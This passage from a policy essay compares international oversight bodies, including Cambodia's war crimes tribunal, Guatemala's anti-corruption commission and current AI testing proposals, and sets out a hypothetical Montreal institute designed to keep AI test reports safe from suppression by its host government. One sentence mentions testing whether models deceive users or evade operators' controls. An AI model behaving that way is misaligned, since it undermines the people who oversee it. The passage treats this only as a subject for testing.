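Somebody still had to send the file. ECCC's *Decision on International Co-Prosecutors' Immediate Appeal of the Trial Chamber's Effective Termination* (2020) sets out what followed:

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 January | One clerk of the Pre-Trial Chamber tells the records office to notify the Trial Chamber; another tells it to archive the file |
| 31 January | The administration asks the Pre-Trial Chamber which instruction to follow and gets no answer |
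| 3 April | The Trial Chamber announces that it cannot act without the file; its Cambodian judges add that there will be no trial "now or in the future" |
| 9 April | The Trial Chamber's staff return the international prosecutor's documents, marked "Return to sender" |
| 10 August | The Supreme Court Chamber ends the case |

The Supreme Court Chamber reasoned that both orders were illegal and therefore void, so there was no indictment to try. It also criticised the Pre-Trial Chamber for not writing a valid order of its own when it could have. The decision needed five votes and only four of the judges were Cambodian, so at least one foreign judge must have agreed and the result was not simply a Cambodian veto.

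Ao An had made a reasonable argument for the decision, which was that nobody should stand trial on an unlawful order when another order from the same office cleared them. The foreign judges of the Pre-Trial Chamber had answered that he would have faced trial if everyone had followed the rules, so he should not benefit from the investigating judges' misconduct. Their argument seems stronger as a matter of institutional design, because a default rule gives no protection if officials can escape it by breaking it.

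The remaining suspects, Meas Muth and Yim Tith, benefited from similar disputes. According to the ECCC, its Supreme Court Chamber refused to send either of them to trial.

The agreement prevented Cambodian officials from openly stopping an investigation, but it did not compel them to help with the next step. The default rule covered the decision to proceed but did not name a clerk who had to forward the file if the judges disagreed, and this small administrative gap stopped the case.

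### Convictions and cost

The court convicted three people and sentenced each to life in prison. They were Nuon Chea, the Khmer Rouge's second-in-command; Khieu Samphan, its head of state; and Kaing Guek Eav, known as Duch, who ran a notorious prison (Gulf News' *Was the Khmer Rouge tribunal worth it*). The court gave its last major judgment in September 2022, on Khieu Samphan's appeal.

The court cost $407 million between 2006 and 2023, according to figures the Cambodian minister Vongsey Vissoth gave in a speech reported by The Phnom Penh Post. Foreign donors paid 72% of this, the UN 16% and Cambodia 12%. That is about $136 million for each person convicted, though the money also paid for the abandoned investigations, victims' participation and an archive of about 2.4 million pages.

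The number of convictions is a poor measure of the Cambodian court's independence. Hun Sen opposed any further indictments, and nobody went on trial against the government's wishes. Farr (2023) defends the court's record by pointing out that the International Criminal Court, which works in many countries, has not convicted many more people. He has a point, since trials of former heads of state are slow and expensive.

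The funding did not give the UN much control over this. Foreign funders paid nearly nine tenths of the cost, but stopping their payments would have closed the court before it finished trying the most important leaders. Exercising the UN's right to withdraw would therefore have done the most harm while those trials were under way.

### Ciorciari's comparison of six countries

Ciorciari studied six arrangements in which foreigners exercised authority that normally belongs to state officials. He chose the most prominent and best funded, partly because others treat them as models and partly to give his argument that sharing authority is difficult a hard test. If well-funded arrangements with strong foreign backing still struggled, poorer ones would probably do worse.

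| Country | Arrangement | What Ciorciari found |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Mixed war crimes court | Performed well, because the government, the UN and the public wanted similar things |
| Cambodia | Mixed war crimes court | Credible trials where the government's interests matched the UN's |
| Lebanon | Mixed court for a political assassination | Imposed by the Security Council; could not catch its suspects |
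| Timor-Leste | UN police working with local police | Useful in the 2006 crisis; interests drifted apart afterwards |
| Guatemala | Commission of investigators | Strong results and public support, then closure |
| Liberia | Foreign co-signature of payments | Useful while President Johnson Sirleaf governed; reforms hard to sustain |

He concludes that these arrangements work when local leaders, outsiders and the public want compatible things, and that this is uncommon. Even the successful ones were much better at delivering services, such as trials or policing, than at reforming local institutions.

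The six cases in the comparison differ in too many ways to show how much each cause matters. Whether the parties' interests matched is also hard to measure except by how well they cooperated, which makes the conclusion partly circular. Cambodia is the best evidence for his view, because the same court, with the same rules and mostly the same staff, tried the suspects the government wanted tried but failed to try the others.

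All six countries were weak or badly divided when the foreigners arrived. If a rich country signed such an agreement, its consent might be more genuine and the arrangement might last longer.

### The objection that foreign control is undemocratic

The commissioner answered to the UN and depended on foreign governments for money. Guatemalan voters could not remove him, yet he could help bring down a president they had elected. Ciorciari remarks that few, if any, of the commission's sponsors would have accepted such a body at home. This objection would still apply if every investigation had been fair, because it concerns who has the right to exercise the power.

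Supporters can reply that Guatemala invited the commission and renewed its mandate five times. Some of the commission's staff were Guatemalan, and local prosecutors and judges handled its cases under Guatemalan law. In Cambodia, most of the tribunal's judges were Cambodian, and Vissoth praised it for fully preserving the country's sovereignty.

Ciorciari thinks a government's consent helps to legitimize such arrangements but is seldom enough, because a weak state may agree only under pressure. He therefore thinks they must earn most of their legitimacy by serving the public better than the state does. Guatemala's commission did so, judging by the polls. But popularity is a weak substitute for accountability, because a popular commissioner could still pursue the wrong person and the public would have no way to dismiss him.

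If an elected government's consent made the Guatemalan commission legitimate, then an elected government could presumably withdraw that consent and end the commission. But Morales had a conflict of interest when he decided to do so, because his own family was under investigation. A fairer procedure would have given the decision to parliament or to voters, although many members of parliament might have had the same conflict.

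The objection is weaker for an AI evaluation body because such a body does not arrest, convict or fine anyone. If testers find that a model helps people to build a bomb, elected ministers still decide whether to restrict the model. Foreign supervisors who protect the finding leave that decision with the ministers and give voters better information to judge it. The supervisors would need a much stronger justification if test results automatically kept a product off the market.

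### Renewal dates

Each renewal gives the host government a chance to end the arrangement without breaching it. Suppose a government has a 90% chance of renewing each time, independently of the other renewals. A body with a two-year mandate needs five renewals to last 12 years, and the chance of getting all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A body with a six-year mandate needs only one, so its chance is 90%. In practice, a government is most likely to refuse just after an unwelcome finding, and under a two-year mandate the next renewal is always due within two years.

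A mandate's end date also affects how people work before it. Testers whose mandate is up for renewal in March might postpone a damaging report until April. The UN and its donors had the same problem in Guatemala, where nearly half of the convictions came in the final two years, but the president also refused to renew the mandate during that period.

An agreement for an AI evaluation body could continue automatically unless the host's parliament voted publicly to end it, with two years' notice. The host could still leave, as a democracy should be able to, but a minister could not close the body by not signing a renewal letter.

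Some governments would refuse to sign an open-ended agreement. A trial period of about three years, after which the agreement would automatically become permanent, might persuade them. A government could still withdraw when the trial ended, but by then the body would probably have published little that hurt anyone.

### Voting rules that avoid deadlock

The voting arithmetic of Cambodia's chambers applies to any mixed board. On a board of *h* host members and *f* foreign members, a decision that requires *t* votes needs at least *t − h* foreign votes and at least *t − f* host votes. With three host members and four foreign members, a threshold of four lets the foreign members decide alone. A threshold of five requires at least two foreign votes and one host vote, so either group can block a decision by voting together.

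When national and international members can each block a decision, the default rule determines what happens if they disagree. Cambodia's rule that cases should proceed in a deadlock was sensible, and an AI evaluation body could likewise publish a report unless five of its seven members vote to withhold it. For some other decisions, not acting is the safer default. If members cannot agree whether to give another country's testers a working method for attacking power grids, they should not share it.

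The default also has to take effect without help from the people who oppose it. The body could remove any dangerous instructions from each finished report and then deposit the report with a law firm in another country. The firm would publish the report after 30 days unless it received an order with five signatures. No records office would then have to choose between contradictory instructions, and a chair could not delay publication by refusing to answer letters.

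Giving an evaluation body paired directors would be a mistake. Cambodia's paired officials were meant to watch each other, but they could do little together once they disagreed, and each could claim to speak for the office. A single director whom the supervisors can protect, with a board that decides only a few listed questions, seems much less likely to lead to deadlock.

### Prosecutors and evaluators

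A prosecutor needs the host government at nearly every step, for search warrants, arrests, witness protection and a court to hear the case. That is why Guatemala's commission achieved much more under helpful attorneys general than under Florido. An AI evaluator needs much less from the host, because once it has a model, computers and staff, it can finish a test without the police or the courts. After Morales shut him out, Velásquez could do little more than present a report by video, but a report is an evaluator's main product.

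The host government can still obstruct the earlier steps, because the evaluator may need its help to get visas, classified information about threats or access to a developer's unreleased model. Here too, the evaluator would benefit from the power to demand the removal of uncooperative officials, which Castresana used against Florido. It could demand the removal of a security official who held up every request for months, though this would work only if the host government was willing to comply.

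Hosts also have less reason to attack an evaluator than an anti-corruption commission. Morales's brother and son faced criminal charges, whereas a minister who dislikes a test result usually risks only embarrassment or a quarrel with a company. The fate of the Guatemalan and Honduran commissions is therefore a pessimistic guide to how AI evaluators would fare. But a report that threatened a country's largest technology company could give the host a much stronger reason to attack, and the company would have money for lobbyists.

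An AI evaluation body faces weaker checks on its mistakes than the commission did. Defence lawyers could challenge the commission's evidence in court, and judges could acquit, but nobody automatically challenges an AI test's results. If testers wrongly report that a model can design a pathogen, the developer may lose customers before anyone notices the error. The body should therefore let developers reply in public and let an outside laboratory repeat disputed tests, but neither should be able to stop publication.

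## Proposals for internationally supervised AI evaluation

Governments, companies and researchers have recently proposed several international AI bodies that could test models or oversee the testing. The proposals concentrate on what such a body would do, and most do not specify who could dismiss its director or withhold a report. None can therefore be adopted as is to keep testers independent of their host government.

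### Britain's offer and the Manchester Compact

In November 2026, Andy Burnham made the British institute's expertise available to other countries without offering them any say over the institute. A partner country might get help testing a chatbot for its hospitals, but it could not make Britain release a finding.

The "Manchester Compact" could go further. Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies, to agree to it during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office describes four "guardrails" for it: humans should be able to notice when AI goes wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and the public should have reason to trust that AI is a force for good. The experts' independence seems to mean independence from developers, and none of the guardrails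 would protect experts from a government that employs them.

The British institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. If the standards covered testers as well as models, for example by setting publication dates, Britain would have to meet them too. But the G20 normally works by consensus, so either the United States or China could block such a rule.

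Britain's latest budget also set aside £500 million for testing advanced models, for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. This makes a foreign threat to withhold money from Britain even weaker, however much of the £500 million reaches the institute.

### American-led bodies

OpenAI supports a global AI body led by the United States and including China, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. The body would develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and coordinate policy on dangerous uses. The reported plan does not settle where the body would be based, who would fund it or whether it would test models itself. Chinese and American members would each have strong reason to expose a lenient report on the other country's models. But if both countries had vetoes, they might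 use them to protect their own companies.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, published a more definite plan in July 2026. He proposed an American-led standards body resembling FINRA, which the American brokerage industry funds and a federal agency supervises. As Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later a condition of releasing a model in the United States.

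This plan offers the most reliable access to models, because few American developers could give up their home market. But it would put the testers under the government that told its own evaluation centre to stop publishing.

Nguyen and colleagues expect the EU, the UK, South Korea and Japan to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as a judge of international standards. They recommend reserving seats for allied governments and letting AI companies pay for shared testing tools but not for defining what counts as safe. Limiting what companies can fund would help the body resist pressure from developers. Allied seats would do little against pressure from the White House unless they came with votes on appointments and publication.

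### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Brazil and Serbia, signed the charter of China's proposed organisation in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. By November the organisation had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the charter, according to Chinese foreign ministry remarks reported by the business news outlet Yicai. Russia accepted the charter by a government decree that took effect on 26 November, according to the Russian site Klerk. The charter needs three ratifications to enter into force, and it is unclear whether a third country has ratified it.

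*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) calls the organisation independent and intergovernmental. Its headquarters will be in Shanghai, but no host agreement with China is publicly known. Without one, it is uncertain how far its staff would be protected from Chinese police and courts.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, analyses the charter article by article. The charter creates a secretariat and a council of all the members. The council decides by consensus if it can, and otherwise by two thirds of the members present and voting. A quorum is two thirds of all members. If all 38 founding members joined, 26 would make a quorum and 18 could carry a decision. With only three members, two would make a quorum, and Magliveras warns that a single vote could then be enough. That could happen only if the other member present abstained, since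 one vote out of two is less than two thirds, but his point that the organisation would be fragile at the start is sound.

Members would pay yearly contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, which sorts countries into classes. The organisation could also take money from companies and individuals if its council approved and the gift did not distort its work. A member could leave with a year's notice.

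The charter's functions include coordinating technical standards, building members' AI skills and matching countries that need technology with those that supply it, but not testing models. Chinese state television, in a report reposted by the technology site IT Home, assured countries that membership would not place unnecessary constraints on their AI development. The council can create subsidiary bodies, so it could set up a testing institute later. Such an institute would need its own protections, because the charter commits to independence only in general terms, and governments elsewhere have easily got round similarly general clauses.

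### A treaty for a network of institutes

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty covering any model trained with more than a set amount of computing. Developers of these models would need audits of the models, their information security and their risk management. An international network of AI institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

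The institutes would probably have to accept each other's results. The most thorough tests require deep access to a model and staff with security clearances, so an institute may be able to run them only on models from its own country. Scholefield and colleagues take this point from earlier research. It is realistic, but relying on other institutes' results makes interference by host governments more dangerous. Japan, for example, would have to rely on an American government office to test American models, and that office's findings could halt a project worth billions of dollars to an American company.

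A recognised test result would also need careful wording. The British institute said in 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe, so a foreign regulator would be accepting evidence about particular dangers, along with the choices made in producing it.

The same review describes another proposal, by Trager and others, that could help with this problem. An international organisation would certify countries instead of companies, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. The inspectors could also check each institute's record, for example by comparing the tests it had finished with the reports it had published. A government that suppressed a report could then lose its certificate, which would give its AI companies a strong reason to complain.

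### How a UN panel could limit governments' influence

In April 2025, while the UN was still negotiating its scientific panel on AI, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall) recommended ways to protect the panel from government influence. The panel would review research, so it would not need to obtain models.

Morse and colleagues propose that the Secretary-General nominate 15 to 20 experts who do not work for governments or AI companies, subject to approval by a council of 40 states. The experts would write a yearly report, which the council could change only by a two-thirds vote. Any state could record its dissent in a footnote. Morse and colleagues think that independent experts would give the report scientific credibility, and that a limited role for states would make governments more likely to use it. They prefer a two-thirds rule to the consensus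 that the UN's climate panel requires because AI changes too quickly for long negotiations.

If all 40 states voted, changing a sentence would take 27 votes, so 14 states could block the change. But the final report also needs approval by two thirds, so 14 states could reject the whole report. The panel's working groups would provide one protection, since they would already have published their own drafts without asking the council. The experts' two-year terms are another danger, because experts could seek renewal and so have a reason to avoid offending the council.

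An evaluation body could adopt the footnotes, which the International AI Safety Report also allows. It could not exclude all government employees from its staff, because many of the best testers work for national institutes, but that rule would suit its board better.

| Proposal | Host | Who pays | Who appoints | Who tests | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's offer | Britain | Britain | British government | British institute | Britain |
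| OpenAI's global body | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Unclear | Not settled |
| Hassabis's standards body | United States | Probably industry | Not settled | The body | Not settled |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China | Members and approved donors | Council elects its chair | Nobody at present | Probably the council |
| Treaty network | Each institute's country | Presumably each government | Presumably each government | National institutes | Presumably each institute |
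| UN panel as Morse and colleagues proposed it | UN | Not settled | Secretary-General and 40 states | Nobody | Experts, then two thirds of the council |

### A worked design

A more detailed, hypothetical design shows what a founding agreement could add. In it, Canada hosts an evaluation institute in Montreal and pays £24 million of the institute's £60 million yearly budget. Britain, France, Japan and South Korea pay £9 million each. Canada names three of the seven board members, and the other countries name one each.

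| Subject | Terms of the agreement |
|---|---|
| Director | A single six-year term. Appointment takes five votes. Dismissal takes five votes and a finding of misconduct or incapacity by an arbitration panel. |
| Money | The members keep a reserve of £60 million in a bank in Tokyo, which can pay staff and suppliers directly. |
| Records | An encrypted copy of each day's test logs goes to Japan that evening. Any two of three keyholders can open it, and only one is Canadian. |
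| Publication | Staff deposit a draft with a Tokyo law firm when testing ends. The firm publishes the report after 30 days unless five board members vote to withhold it. |
| Secrets | Canada has 14 days to request the removal of instructions for attacks or weapons. It cannot remove scores or conclusions, and the report notes every removal. |
| Models | Developers sign contracts with the institute itself, which may announce any refusal. |
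| Staff and premises | Staff of every nationality have lifelong immunity for their official work. Canada may not search the premises. |

Some of these terms are ordinary. In *Annex I* of an international centre's founding convention, which covers the centre's host, the host state promises not to search, requisition or confiscate the centre's property. The UK government's *UK European Forest Institute Host Country Agreement* (2024) refers to the customary guarantees that international organisations can function independently. The terms on publication and records are much more unusual, and a government would probably resist them most.

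### The host dismisses the director

Suppose the institute finds that a Canadian company's model helps users break into hospital networks. Two days later, the industry minister announces that the director has misused her travel budget and is no longer in charge.

The announcement has no legal effect. Dismissing her requires five votes, including at least two from foreign members, and a panel's finding that she misused the money. She stays in her post until the panel decides. The report also comes out on time, because the law firm in Tokyo has the draft and does not need her signature.

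Canada might then stop paying. The reserve would replace Canada's £24 million a year for two and a half years, long enough to finish the current tests and look for another host. If Canada instead locked staff out of the building, no clause could restore their access. They could work elsewhere for a while and continue the analysis using the logs in Japan, but they might have to rent new computers.

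The agreement gives less protection when the director's term ends. Any appointment needs at least one Canadian vote, so the three Canadian members could reject every forceful candidate until the others accepted a timid one. A default appointment procedure would reduce this danger. If no candidate got five votes within 90 days, for instance, a committee of scientific academies could choose from the shortlist. Canada might refuse to sign an agreement with such a rule, since it would lose its only guaranteed say over who runs an institute on its territory.

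### The host classifies a finding

In another case, the institute finds that a model can plan an attack on the control systems of a type of power station common in Canada. Ten days after the test, the government classifies the whole report.

Canada has a legitimate reason to keep some of this secret, and the agreement lets it remove the working attack plan, but not the score or the conclusion that the model could plan the attack. A Canadian court might still enforce the secrecy order against anyone in Montreal, but the law firm received the draft before the order, and the logs went to Japan on the evening of each test. A host has much less control over records that have already left the country, as WADA's copy of the Moscow laboratory's database showed. The firm publishes the shortened report on the 30th day, with a note that Canada asked for a removal.

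This works only if Japan lets the firm publish. Allies commonly promise to protect each other's classified information, and a Japanese minister might value intelligence from Canada more than one report on an AI model. The members could store the records in a country without such ties to the host, but Canada's security services would then trust the arrangement less. The best compromise might be a law requiring the second country to let its courts decide, although courts often defer to governments on security.

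No clause helps if the information used in a test is already secret. Suppose Canada's intelligence service tells the testers about a weakness that foreign hackers are already using, on condition that everything based on it stays secret. The test result is then secret too, and no publishable draft reaches Tokyo. The institute could refuse such information, but it would then miss some of the most important dangers. Or it could run a similar test using only public information and publish those results, which would at least give outsiders something to compare with the government's account.

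### A developer's home state blocks access

In the last case, Canada does nothing wrong, but the White House asks an American developer not to give its new model to the institute, as it did with British testers in 2026, and the developer complies.

The institute can announce that it asked for the model on 3 March and was refused on 10 March, and it can sue under its contract, but neither step gives it a model to test. Keeping the director, the reserve and the records in Japan safe does not solve this problem.

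The five governments could jointly ask Washington, or pass laws to keep the model off their markets until the institute had tested it. Such laws, like the British committee's proposed regulator, would have little force before the model went on sale. Once the public could use the model, the testers could too, but only with its safeguards in place.

The United States could join the agreement and promise access to models. It could then threaten to withhold the next model if it disliked a report, which would give it influence beyond its votes. Moving the institute to the United States would make this problem worse. The United States is the country best able to guarantee access, but its interference would also do the most damage, and changing how votes are divided would not solve that problem.

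### Secrecy and espionage

An opponent of international supervision could argue that these tests understate the difficulty, because intelligence agencies would never share their best information with a body whose board includes foreigners. National institutes would then run better tests for cyberattack and biological weapons risks than the international body.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting a small group of intelligence officials with security clearances help improve the design of tests, but not write them. They would divide results into public ratings, confidential findings for the developer and classified details of dangerous capabilities. They want these levels in place before the first sensitive finding, because classification tends to expand when nobody has defined its limits. This arrangement would probably satisfy close allies in many cases, but it would not satisfy rivals such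 as the United States and China. An institute with both countries on its board might do better to leave the most sensitive weapons tests to national institutes. It could still test whether models deceive their users or evade their operators' controls, where secret intelligence is less useful.

Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to models from every leading developer would also be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. A foreign board member could reveal what a rival's model can do, and copying the logs to a second country creates another place from which they could be stolen.

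The institute can reduce these risks by testing models on the developers' own servers, so that it never holds a copy of the model. Splitting the key to the stored logs into three parts also helps. If spies had a 5% chance each year of stealing any one part, independently of the others, their chance of getting at least two would be about 0.7%, and they would still have to steal the encrypted logs. But splitting the key protects only the copy in Japan. Testers in Montreal need readable results while they work, so spies would probably try to steal the results there.

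Board members do not need to see those results, because they can approve a budget and a yearly list of subjects without learning how a particular attack works. National institutes are targets too, so the relevant measure is how much risk foreigners add. That added risk is small if the testers are carefully vetted and the board sees little, but a developer or an intelligence agency may reasonably consider even a small risk too high.

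### Developers' refusal and slow decisions

Developers now decide for each release whether to give testers access, usually under a confidentiality agreement. They could refuse a new international tester simply because it would be another place secrets could leak from.

Foreign governments can make cooperation worthwhile by accepting one test in place of five. Nguyen and colleagues also want developers to commit for several years to providing both money and access, including access to models they use only internally, so that neither can be withdrawn unnoticed. This would improve on separate permissions for each model, but it would make the testers depend on the developers for income, and a developer facing a very damaging finding might still break the agreement. A legal condition on sales, such as the one in Hassabis's plan, is a stronger incentive and would work best in a market that developers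 cannot afford to lose.

Even willing developers would worry about delay. Under Hassabis's plan, testers get a model at most 30 days before its release. If a board spent three weeks of that time agreeing on which dangers to test for, testers would have about a week left.

The board should stay out of individual tests. In the worked design, the director could start a test the day a model arrived and warn the developer about a serious flaw the day her staff found it. The board would vote only on appointments, the budget, the yearly list of subjects to test, and requests to withhold a report. Members could still disagree about the list, so the previous year's list should stay in force until they agree on a new one. That list might not cover a newly discovered danger, so the director would need permission to spend part of the budget on unplanned tests.
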